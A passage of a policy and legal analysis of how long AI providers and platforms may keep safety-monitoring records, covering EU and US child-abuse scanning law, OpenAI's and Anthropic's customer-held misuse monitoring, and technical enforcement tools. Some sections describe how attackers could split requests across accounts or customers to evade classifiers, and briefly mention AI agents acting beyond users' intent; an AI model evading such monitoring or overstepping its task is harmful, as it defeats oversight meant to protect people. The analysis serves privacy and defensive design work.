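A company may store the data "no longer than strictly necessary" for the relevant purpose, and never for more than 12 months after identifying the suspected abuse. A company that needs a match only to report it must therefore delete it much sooner. Recital 19 adds that companies should delete data "immediately and permanently" if they find nothing suspicious. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but Article 3 also limits all the processing to what is strictly necessary.

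The list explicitly allows suspension and police use, so it is not especially lenient towards users. Its main effect is to stop the company from adding a sixth purpose, even one that might pass the GDPR's compatibility test. For example, the company cannot keep a match to train a classifier, whereas Anthropic does use flagged chats this way.

Other conditions deal with mistakes. The company can report matches to known images automatically, but a person must confirm any previously unknown image or suspected grooming (an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual abuse) before the company reports it. Users must be able to complain to the company, and if it blocks them, it must tell them how to complain to a regulator or go to court. Each year the company must publish its error rates, the number of complaints and their outcomes.

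These limits do not apply to whoever receives a report. All the companies in the Commission's evaluations reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that passes reports to the police. According to the regulation's preamble, such organizations may not be subject to the GDPR.

### What the companies reported

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives these error rates:

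| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of automatically flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items it acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed on appeal, with only three images identified in two years |
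| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data, according to the company |

The figures aren't comparable because Meta's rate includes only mistakes that somebody appealed, and a person wrongly linked to child abuse may be too frightened or ashamed to appeal. In 2023, users appealed Meta's action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600 of them, or 4.6%. That is 14 times the published rate. Neither rate is the true error rate, and measuring that would require checking a random sample.

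Yubo's figures are the most relevant to AI assistants because its software had to assess new images and conversations. A classifier for suicide risk or violence similarly has to infer what someone means. Moderators took no action on one in five of the cases Yubo's software flagged as grooming in 2023. Google's rate, by contrast, is for matching images against known material. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, is wrong at most once in 50 billion times.

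The European Commission's first evaluation, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), found that companies supplied data that was hard to compare. X reported suspending about 2.3 million accounts in 2022, but it was unclear whether they were all in the EU. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but no company used it for that year's figures, and the companies said it had arrived too late.

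Governments' figures were no better. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, while Poland told the Commission it had received 117.

Compliance with the storage limit is also hard to verify because the companies describe their own practices. Google said it kept detected material for at most 12 months, and Meta and LinkedIn said the same for 2024. Yubo said it "usually" kept moderation data for 12 months. None of them told the Commission whether it had carried out the required privacy assessment before scanning.

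The European Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the law was proportionate, but saw "no indications" that it was not. This is weak support, because the missing figures are the ones that could have shown a problem. The evidence of benefits is more convincing, though they are hard to count. Companies removed millions of images, and police identified thousands of children. However, Germany's count of identified children, by far the largest published for 2024, includes cases unrelated to the internet.

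### False accusations

The best-known false accusation happened in the United States. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Google has people review such images, but reviewers can still make mistakes, particularly when they cannot see why someone took a photo.

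Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020, and 471 of them turned out not to involve abuse material. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that the police still kept data about people they had cleared. The 2021 regulation would not have prevented this, because its 12-month limit applies only to companies.

### The lapse and the replacement

Legislators first extended the regulation from August 2024 to April 3, 2026. Talks on extending it by another two years failed on March 16, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and the law expired. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*.

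Without the exemption, scanning was probably unlawful wherever national law did not allow it. The list of purposes and the 12-month storage limit also lapsed, because they were conditions of the exemption. For almost four months, the GDPR still applied to any scanning these companies did, but the exemption's permission and specific limits did not. Legislators who want storage limits to outlast an exemption should make them separate duties.

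The Council of the EU completed the adoption of a replacement on July 23, according to its *Voting result* (2026). The European Union's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) repeats the five purposes and the 12-month maximum and applies until April 3, 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, but the EU has still not agreed on it. In June, the Council and Parliament were arguing over whether companies may voluntarily scan all users or must scan only suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Scanning only suspects would fit better with the Court of Justice's passenger ruling, which allowed longer storage only where there was an individual link to a risk. On December 2, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British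 charity, was still urging Ireland to secure a deal before its Council presidency ends this month (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

### The American duty to report and preserve

American law requires much of what EU law only permits. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, but it doesn't have to search for such material. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also increased how long a provider must preserve a report's contents from 90 days to one year. The provider may keep them longer to help reduce online child exploitation.

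AI companies report under this system too. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in the same period of 2024.

This duty helps explain an exception to zero data retention. OpenAI scans images that business customers submit and keeps any that its classifier flags as possible abuse material, even if the customer's contract otherwise rules out storage. A reviewer has to see the image to decide whether OpenAI must report it, and OpenAI must preserve any image it reports.

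One year is therefore the minimum in the United States and the maximum in the EU. The American year starts when the company submits its report, while the EU's 12 months start when it identifies the suspected abuse. If review takes a week, the American duty ends a week after the EU deadline. The EU regulation allows for duties to preserve data under "Union or national law", but that presumably means the law of an EU country. A company subject to both laws could fully comply only by reporting the material on the day it identified it.

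### A closed list for self-harm, violence and cyber risks

A similar statute for AI assistants would need a separate list for each risk, because a use that protects someone in one case can harm them in another. The lists might look like this:

| Risk | Permitted purposes | Excluded uses | Storage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | More careful answers later, urgent contact with a parent or ambulance, letting the user see and dispute the record | Suspension, criminal investigation, insurance, advertising | A few weeks, renewed only after new signs of risk |
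| Violence | Human review, referral of serious threats, bans and detection of returning users, appeals | Job or immigration checks | Short if nobody reviews the flag, up to 12 months if a reviewer confirms it, with reasons for any extension |
| Cyber | Stopping an attack, linking accounts in one campaign, warning victims, appeals | Sharing the names of unconfirmed suspects with other companies | Short for conversations, longer for technical traces that identify no user |

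A 12-month limit would have preserved the Tumbler Ridge flag until the attack, but one case is poor evidence for a general limit.

These categories are harder to define than child abuse material. EU criminal law defines child abuse images, which are generally illegal whatever their owner intends. Talking about suicide is legal. A violent message can be a threat or part of a novel, depending on what the writer means, and the same code can test a company's defenses or breach them. Companies also have no verified database of suicidal remarks to match against. Cyber risks are the most similar to abuse material in this respect, because security companies already exchange hashes of known malware and the addresses of servers used in attacks.

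The regulation requires software that scans text to be "not able to deduce the substance of the content" and able to detect only patterns that suggest abuse. Legislators could not apply this condition to AI assistants, because a classifier has to interpret the substance of a message to distinguish despair from a song lyric, and the assistant has to interpret it to answer. Most of the privacy protection would have to come from limits on what the provider records afterwards.

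A company that finds child sexual abuse material can hand the case to the police, and then has little reason to keep its own copy for long. There is no similar handover after which an AI assistant's note about a user's self-harm has served its purpose, so a law covering such notes would have to rely on an expiry date.

The lists should probably also allow testing classifiers on old cases, a use that the abuse law leaves out. Matching known images needs little testing of this kind, but a system that is wrong as often as Yubo's needs regular checks against real conversations. The statute could permit a small sample, stored separately from account decisions and deleted when the test ends, as *Digi* requires.

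A closed list can also exclude a useful purpose that nobody thought of. The 2021 list, for example, doesn't mention warning a child whom an adult is grooming. Legislators could let a regulator approve new purposes after a public consultation, without letting the company approve them alone.

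## OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for monitoring records held by the customer

A closed list of purposes, like the one in the EU's scanning law, works only if the company holding the records follows it. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which depend less on the provider's compliance but are only for business customers. In both systems, the records needed to detect misuse are in the customer's own storage, and the provider's software analyzes them without letting the provider's staff read them.

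### What zero data retention covers

Both companies built these systems to keep offering zero data retention for their strongest models. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the American consultancy Convective, describes zero data retention as one name for several separate promises. At OpenAI, a business must first get approval. OpenAI then stores none of the business's prompts or responses after answering, does not let staff review them, and does not train on them unless the business agrees. In return, the business must make sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules.

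OpenAI's developer documentation excludes some features from zero data retention, including uploaded files and large batch jobs. Features that qualify can still hold data for a short time: about ten minutes for a response that the model prepares in the background, an hour for some audio, and up to 24 hours for a cache on the machine that runs the model. The exception for suspected child abuse images also applies. The short periods are easy to justify because the service needs them to work, but a hospital that promised its patients "zero" storage would be exaggerating.

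### One record in Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed the system on August 19 in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It began a phased rollout to API customers on September 22, according to Convective, which also summarizes OpenAI's implementation guide. Suppose a programmer at a bank asks the model how to test a login page for a known weakness. The exchange would go through these steps:

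1. A classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier refers it for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it, the system makes a record.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. It writes the record to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days away. The bank must not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.
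5. Automated systems compare the record with related ones and look for a pattern.
6. If they find one, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category of the activity and its severity, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

OpenAI's announcement confirms that the customer stores the records, that the analysis is automated and that the alert is limited. The 30-day expiry, the index and the rollout date come from Convective.

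The first step is good data minimization, because the bank doesn't have to store every exchange, but it may also be the weakest point for detection. Suppose an attacker splits a project into ten requests that the classifier labels harmless, and the system randomly samples 5% of such requests. The system must store at least two of the ten to detect any connection, and the chance of that is about 9%. Sampling 20% would raise the chance to about 62%, but the bank would store four times as much innocent traffic. These rates are invented, and a real sampling policy could watch suspicious accounts more closely.

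### When OpenAI keeps the content

Two other arrangements have similar names but leave the text with OpenAI. Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires review. That exception suggests OpenAI could make the content readable if it had to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for severe risks, its staff may read the flagged content it keeps.

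OpenAI can impose either arrangement on a customer after giving written notice. Its documentation does not limit Private Retention to severe risks, so a customer who chose OpenAI because it stores nothing could lose that protection without being suspected of anything.

In August OpenAI also announced that it was developing an option in which it would store the content but encrypt it with keys the customer controls. Its Enterprise Key Management service already does something similar. One key encrypts the data, and a master key in the customer's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft encrypts that key, so OpenAI's systems cannot read the data without the customer's key service. It is not clear whether Private Safety Processing uses the same arrangement, but Convective reports that when a customer turns on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record.

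### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced EFS on September 1 after working on it with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. The company planned to make it broadly available in the fall. The public beta began in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), published on November 24.

According to Pogorelec, if the bank's programmer used Claude instead, the prompt and response would go to the bank's cloud storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners would keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems would then analyze a rolling window of the bank's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen login details, and AI agents doing things their users never intended, such as breaking into an internal database. If the systems found something,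 they would create a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses. The bank's security team could collect it from storage or feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts. Staff at the bank would investigate, as *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes.

Anthropic wrote in September that customers could separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic's staff might therefore still have reviewed flagged content from a bank that chose only the storage. Pogorelec describes the beta as closed to staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies, so either Anthropic has made automated review standard or the description assumes a customer has chosen all three options. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

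| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | The customer, at Amazon or Microsoft | The customer, at Amazon or Google in the beta |
| How much the customer stores | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Apparently all traffic in a rolling window |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add its own key, and OpenAI's key is then not enough | The customer |
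| Who can read the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company, and staff the customer authorizes |
| Who receives alerts | The customer in full, OpenAI only the category and severity | The customer, as a Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the provider retains | An index, storage references and the limited alert | No content after the transfer, but Anthropic has not specified what else |
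| Status | Phased rollout since September 22 | Public beta since late November |

The two systems differ most in what the provider learns. OpenAI always learns that something happened and roughly how serious it was. Anthropic stressed in September that flags go directly to the customer, but did not say whether it also receives a shortened version.

### Staff access and software access

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes between preventing employees from seeing data and preventing systems from seeing it. To scan a conversation, the provider's software has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is stored. OpenAI promises only that its "personnel" will have no access, which is consistent with this distinction.

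Provider employees who can change the scanning program could make it look for a new subject, such as union organizing, or copy a sentence into the alert. The bank's keys would not prevent this if its key service kept approving the program's requests. The bank's control also depends on where the program runs. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which sounds like software in the customer's environment, where the bank could block unexpected outgoing data. But Pogorelec describes automated systems on the provider's side that have access to the content. If the text is sent to Anthropic's computers for analysis, the bank has much less control over what happens there.

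Keeping staff from reading conversations is still worthwhile. A human reviewer, unlike software, can recognize a neighbor's name or gossip about a patient, and someone who has read a whole conversation can reveal far more than a program with a fixed output. Anthropic's 30-day rule, which some business customers rejected in June, allowed approved employees to open flagged conversations, so EFS removes a real intrusion.

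Data-protection law still applies to the provider when the customer holds the records. The GDPR covers operations on personal data "whether or not by automated means", so scanning a conversation with software needs a legal basis even if nobody reads the result. A company can also share responsibility for data it cannot access. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German education company was a joint controller with Facebook of data about visitors to its Facebook page, although Facebook gave it only anonymous statistics. The company had helped to determine why and how Facebook collected the data by setting up the page and choosing criteria for the statistics. A provider that decides which patterns count as dangerous, and makes monitoring a condition of using its model, arguably has more influence than the education company had.

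The bank would probably also be a controller, since it investigates the alerts and decides how to act on them. Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who does what, and lets people exercise their rights against either of them. An employee whose bank refused to explain a flag could then ask OpenAI, although OpenAI could truthfully answer that it had only a category and a number.

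### The same 30 days in the customer's storage

Moving a record to the customer's storage does not shorten how long it exists. Under EFS, customers were to keep data for 30 days, the same period Anthropic had required on its own servers, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. At OpenAI, Private Safety Processing can leave a customer that had zero data retention with up to 30 days of records that did not exist before, and Convective warns that the customer's access controls and retention policy must now account for them.

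Storage limitation applies to these records too. Suppose a patient uses a hospital's assistant and five days later asks the hospital to erase the conversation. The hospital's agreement with OpenAI forbids storage settings that delete records early, but a contract with a supplier is not one of the exceptions to the right of erasure. The hospital would have to show that it still needed the record, perhaps for security, or delete that one record by hand. It would be sensible for OpenAI to explicitly allow such manual deletions.

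Storing the records with the customer reduces some risks. A thief who broke into Anthropic's storage under the June rule might have reached many companies' conversations at once, whereas each bank's storage holds only its own. The provider also has a harder time putting the text to a new use. Crisis Text Line could share its stored conversations with a commercial partner because it had them. Anthropic has no comparable archive of an EFS customer's text after the transfer, and Pogorelec reports that it does not use the data to train models or classifiers.

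The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs did not cover customers with zero data retention. Under customer-held monitoring, however, a former employee suing the bank could request the records in the bank's storage, and someone suing OpenAI might also seek them. US federal rules require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI has control because it can read the records through software. OpenAI would reply that it can use them only for automated scanning. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had addressed this question by early September.

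### Trusted execution environments

Customers would not have to rely on the provider's description of its software if they could check which program was reading their data. A trusted execution environment makes this possible. It is a protected area inside a processor, and the hardware encrypts the area's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read what is in it. A customer can verify it from outside through a process called remote attestation:

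1. When the protected area starts, the hardware calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the program it has loaded.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the customer releases the key to its data. If not, it sends nothing.

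The journal app solstone is a practical example of this. In *confidential processing*, its developers, jer and extro (2026), explain that the app can send work too heavy for a user's own computer to a machine in Microsoft's cloud. The app first checks signed evidence from the processor, the graphics chip and a component that records what the machine loaded at startup. The correct values are part of the open-source app, so the company cannot change what the app accepts without publishing a new release. If any check fails, the app keeps the user's text on the device.

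The same design would suit customer-held monitoring. The bank's key service could release keys only to an approved scanning program, and that program could be restricted to outputting a category and a severity. The provider's staff could then neither read the text nor secretly replace the program.

Neither company mentioned trusted execution environments when it announced its system. OpenAI is clearly interested in them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that this kind of hardware can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. But the talk's summary calls the subject "an open area of exploration" and does not connect it to Private Safety Processing. Customers should therefore not assume that either system uses one unless the provider confirms it and gives them a way to check.

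Attestation also shows only which program is running, not whether that program is fair or accurate. Somebody has to inspect the code to find that out, and a provider has good reasons to keep a misuse classifier secret, since attackers could study it. An independent auditor could examine the classifier and publish its hash, but providers update classifiers often, and each update would need another audit. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

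Trusted execution environments make secret access much harder, but the hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors and could use stolen keys to fake an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a data center's operator could carry it out but a remote hacker could not.

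### Whether an alert without content is personal data

OpenAI could argue that a category and a severity reveal nothing about any particular person. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

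The Court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion relates to that person. But coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because its duty to inform them depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could. The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

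For the bank, an alert that it can trace to its programmer is plainly personal data. The answer for OpenAI depends on what arrives with the alert:

- An alert that identifies only the bank is probably not personal data for OpenAI, because the GDPR protects people and not companies. If 4,000 employees share the account, the alert doesn't single out any of them.
- An alert about a developer who works alone is personal data, because the account belongs to one person whose name and payment details OpenAI is likely to have.
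- An alert with a code for each user is the hardest case. OpenAI encourages businesses to send such a code so that it can act against one abusive user instead of the whole application.

With only a code for the user, OpenAI might be unable to name them without the bank's help. But in *Breyer* (2016) the Court treated visitors' changing internet addresses as personal data for German government websites, because the authorities could obtain a visitor's name from the internet provider after a cyberattack. An alert about a serious attack would create the same situation. OpenAI also invites customers to share relevant information for investigations into verified abuse, which gives it another way to learn the user's name. A contract that forbids the bank to disclose identities would strengthen OpenAI's position, but it could not prevent a prosecutor from demanding them.

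OpenAI would therefore do better to treat alerts with user codes as personal data. Alerts that identify only a large company could fall outside the GDPR when OpenAI holds them, which is a good reason to leave out user codes when they aren't needed. A self-harm alert that can be traced to a person is also health data.

Either way, the customer has to tell people about the monitoring. If the bank collects prompts that identify its staff and sends OpenAI alerts derived from them, the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* suggests that the bank must name OpenAI, or at least its type of business, as a recipient, even if OpenAI cannot identify anyone.

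### Customers that police themselves

With customer-held monitoring, the customer takes over much of the investigation. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said OpenAI wants to hold the alert and have the customer hold the case, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify, and that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

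A large bank can handle this because it has a trained security team that knows whether the programmer was authorized to test the login page, which an outside reviewer could only guess. A company with 20 employees may have nobody to read an alert that arrives on a Friday night.

The arrangement works worst when the customer is the attacker. If a criminal group sets up a software company and qualifies for EFS, it would learn from a Safety Case that it had been detected and could then change its methods. Anthropic would have to rely on checking customers before admitting them and on the classifiers that screen each request as it arrives. OpenAI's limited alert offers more protection because OpenAI can suspend an account without the customer's cooperation.

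Employees may also lose some privacy. Under EFS, the bank decides who can open the stored conversations, so a manager might read an employee's questions about a divorce or a job application. The bank may not have stored such conversations before. The records are meant for detecting serious misuse, and using them to find out who is looking for another job would resemble the employer's use of a security camera to check on a receptionist. Although customer-held monitoring makes function creep harder for the provider, it creates a new opportunity for the employer to misuse the records in this way. The bank could reduce this risk by letting security staff open a conversation only after an alert, and by logging each access.

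### Appeals and missing evidence

If OpenAI suspends the bank's account over a severe cyber alert, OpenAI's staff cannot check whether the alert was correct. OpenAI suggests that customers who want to appeal can share the relevant content. A bank that was testing its own login page may have little objection to this. A law firm might have to choose between losing access to the model and disclosing a client's privileged documents, and a hospital would need a legal basis to send a patient's conversation to OpenAI.

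An employee is in an even weaker position, because the bank may believe the alert and start disciplinary proceedings, and the employee has no contract with OpenAI. The full record should help, because it contains the words that led to the alert. But it normally expires after 30 days, and an internal investigation can easily take longer. The bank should copy the relevant exchange when it opens an investigation and delete the copy when the case ends.

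Providers also lose evidence about their own mistakes. Grow Therapy's clinicians looked for errors by reading conversations, but Anthropic can't read an EFS customer's conversations. It could ask customers how many Safety Cases turned out to be mistaken, which would reveal no content, but their answers would leave out attacks the system missed. Anthropic will presumably have to improve its classifiers mostly with artificial examples and chats from users who have less protection.

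### Attacks across several customers

Both companies justified longer monitoring partly by pointing to attackers who coordinate across accounts. Separate storage makes this coordination harder to detect when the accounts belong to different customers. For example, someone could steal login details from a bank and a hospital, ask about a software flaw through the bank's account and write the attack code through the hospital's. Each customer's storage would contain only half of the pattern, so to detect all of it, the provider's software would have to read and compare both sets of records, or keep some information from each outside the customers' storage.

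EFS also divides monitoring among different operators. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a deployment that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. An attacker who split the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform would face two separate monitoring systems. The operators could exchange technical traces such as hashes of malicious code, which would expose much less than sharing conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly explained how it would connect activity across customers, so it is uncertain how much detection they have given up.

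OpenAI's index may be useful for this purpose, but a detailed index would weaken the claim that OpenAI keeps nothing important. A list of storage locations reveals very little, but if each entry also included the time, a user code, the classifier's score and the subject, OpenAI would have a fairly complete safety record even without the text.

### Consumers

Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer accounts. Free, Plus, Go and Pro users keep their existing data settings, and zero data retention never applied to them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic likewise designed EFS for organizations.

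One reason is that a bank has its own cloud storage, a security team and an interest in catching a dishonest employee, while someone with a personal account has none of these. A provider can't reasonably send the only alert about a threat to the person who made it, because someone planning an attack would delete the records or withhold the key.

This objection applies to only part of the design. A provider could store consumers' conversations itself and let only an attested program in a trusted execution environment read them. The program would release a conversation to a reviewer if it found a serious danger. Staff could not browse the rest, which is the main benefit business customers have now, though consumers would not control the storage. This system would cost more to run, and the program could still misjudge which conversations to release. But people use personal accounts to tell ChatGPT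 and Claude about suicidal thoughts, illnesses and marriages, and those conversations need this protection at least as much as a bank's source code does.

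## Purpose labels, key destruction and anonymous credentials as ways to enforce limits

People with personal accounts can't hold their own safety records the way a bank can, so the limits on those records depend mostly on the provider's promises. Some existing tools could enforce parts of those promises technically. Purpose labels attach a list of permitted uses to a piece of data, and software blocks other uses. Key destruction makes old records unreadable by erasing the keys needed to decrypt them. Anonymous credentials let a service penalize a user without learning who the user is.

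Researchers have paid fairly little attention to using tools such as purpose labels, key destruction and anonymous credentials to enforce purpose limitation and data minimization. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies and found that these two principles were seldom the main subject. They also found little evidence on how systems resolve conflicts between erasure requests and legal duties to keep evidence.

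### Purpose labels in a database

Ordinary access controls determine who can open a file but not why. A reviewer with permission to read suicide flags in order to check the assistant's answers could also use them to choose accounts for suspension. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, proposed checking the purpose as well. (A journal article with nearly the same title followed, by Byun and Li (2008).) For safety records, their method would work like this:

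1. The company arranges its purposes in a tree. "Safety" might branch into "supporting the user" and "enforcing the rules", and the second of these into "suspension" and "police referral".
2. It gives each record a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones.
3. Anyone who queries the database has to state a purpose.
4. The system rewrites the query so that it returns only data whose label permits that purpose.

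Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting one blocks everything below and above it, and a prohibition overrides a permission. If a note's label allows "safety" but prohibits "suspension", a query for "supporting the user" succeeds, while a query for "safety" fails because safety could include suspension. Employees therefore have to name a narrower purpose, much as the Article 29 Working Party wanted companies to do. But if the company labels the note "safety" and prohibits nothing, every use in the tree is allowed.

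The check takes little computation because it uses only two basic operations on short codes. The storage required depends on how finely the company labels its data. One label can cover a whole table, but a separate label for every entry triples the number of columns.

The weak point is the stated purpose, since a reviewer who wants to suspend someone can type "supporting the user". Byun and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to declare their purpose requires "complete trust on the users". They suggest tying each application to a purpose, or inferring the purpose from the employee's job and the software in use. Their design also doesn't cover what happens after the query, so it doesn't stop the reviewer from pasting the results into a spreadsheet.

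### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta built Policy Zones to keep restrictions attached to data as it moves between programs. Meta (2024) illustrates the system with "banana data" that engineers may use for smoothies but not for banana bread. A web request loads the data and tries to write it to two logs. The system flags both writes as violations, so the engineers label one log as banana data and stop sending the data to the other. They then switch the system from logging mode, which only records violations, to enforcement mode, which blocks them.

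Meta (2025) describes a more serious case, the delivery times and other non-content data from users' messages, which it analyzes partly to detect abuse. The process has five steps:

1. When an app logs the data, it attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA. A separate central configuration lists the purposes for which programs may use data with this label.
2. When a program queries the data, a parser works out which tables it will read and write.
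3. A checking service compares the program's purpose with the permitted ones and checks that the output table has the same label.
4. If the query passes, the service issues a signed token, which the storage system checks when the program asks for the data. Otherwise the system blocks the query.
5. Because the output also has the label, the same checks apply to the next program that uses it.

Models also get the label of the data they are trained on. A spam filter that Meta trains on messaging data gets the MESSAGING_DATA label, so the purpose limits still apply to it inside Meta's systems. An AI company could label its suicide flags in the same way. A program that used those flags to compile a list of accounts to suspend would then fail, and the advertising department couldn't use a detector trained on the flags. This would achieve part of what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want for trained models,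 but only until the model leaves the company.

Meta says that the system took years to build and that a single complex requirement may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. The first version needed far too much computing power. Meta later made the checks ten times as efficient, and they now cover tens of millions of data flows a day. An AI provider with fewer products would have less to label, but it would still have to find every program that handles a safety record.

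Some programs remain outside the system because its parser cannot follow data through general-purpose code as it does through database queries. Meta therefore still separates some data physically. A company also has to finish moving from logging to enforcement, because logging records violations without preventing them.

### Labels that spread too far

Labels can also block harmless uses. If everything derived from a suicide flag inherits its restrictions, then a weekly count of all flags is restricted too, even though it identifies nobody. Over time, labels can cover so much data that they prevent ordinary work, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of AI agents to measure it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The loss of usefulness depended strongly on how the system was connected, with correlations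 of up to 0.96 (1 is a perfect correlation). The number of agents and the distribution of tools among them also made a substantial difference.

Meta's answer is reclassification, which lets an output drop the label if it no longer contains the sensitive information. Depending on the label, this can require expert review or a mathematical technique that hides individuals in statistics. Some such exception is necessary, but it is also the easiest way around the limit. For example, a hurried reviewer might approve a table of "account quality scores" without noticing that the scores come mainly from suicide flags.

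### Checks before a program runs

*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to before the program runs. In its programming language, PurPL, each piece of data is labeled with its permitted purposes, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the data for anything else. In one example, a patient agrees to share her obesity status with a research trial, but a programmer mistakenly writes code that sends her record of sexually transmitted infections. The compiler catches the error before the program handles any real data. The compiled program doesn't need the labels, so the method adds no work at run time.

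PurPL is an early design that its developers have tried only on small examples. A program can pass its checks and still leak a protected fact without copying it. For example, "if this user has a suicide flag, set priority to low" would pass, although anyone who sees the priority can infer the flag. PurPL also does not restrict which part of a program may grant a new purpose, and its developers have not yet proved that the checks are sound.

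AI agents often have more access than a task requires. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that narrows an agent's permissions for each request. If a reviewer asked an agent to summarize this week's flags, the system would hide the tool for exporting them, even if the agent may export data in other tasks. No unsafe action went through in the end-to-end tests, but the system accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates of 9% to 27%. Zhu and Wang assume that whoever runs the server is honest, so the system would not protect users from the company itself.

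### Key destruction

Deleting a file is difficult if copies of it exist on backup tapes and in several data centers. Key destruction avoids having to find them all:

1. The company creates a random encryption key for a group of records, such as everything from one day.
2. It encrypts the records before storing them, so every backup contains only the encrypted version.
3. It keeps the key somewhere else, preferably in hardware that does not allow anyone to copy it out.
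4. When the retention period ends, it erases the key.

Without the key, nobody can read the encrypted copies, including those the company has forgotten about. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the American standard for erasing storage, calls erasing data by destroying its key "cryptographic erase" (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the standard, reports that it now covers how to destroy keys and when keys managed by an outside party may be acceptable (NIST, 2025). The guidance on outside parties matters for an AI company that leaves its keys with a cloud provider, because the company relies on the provider to erase them.

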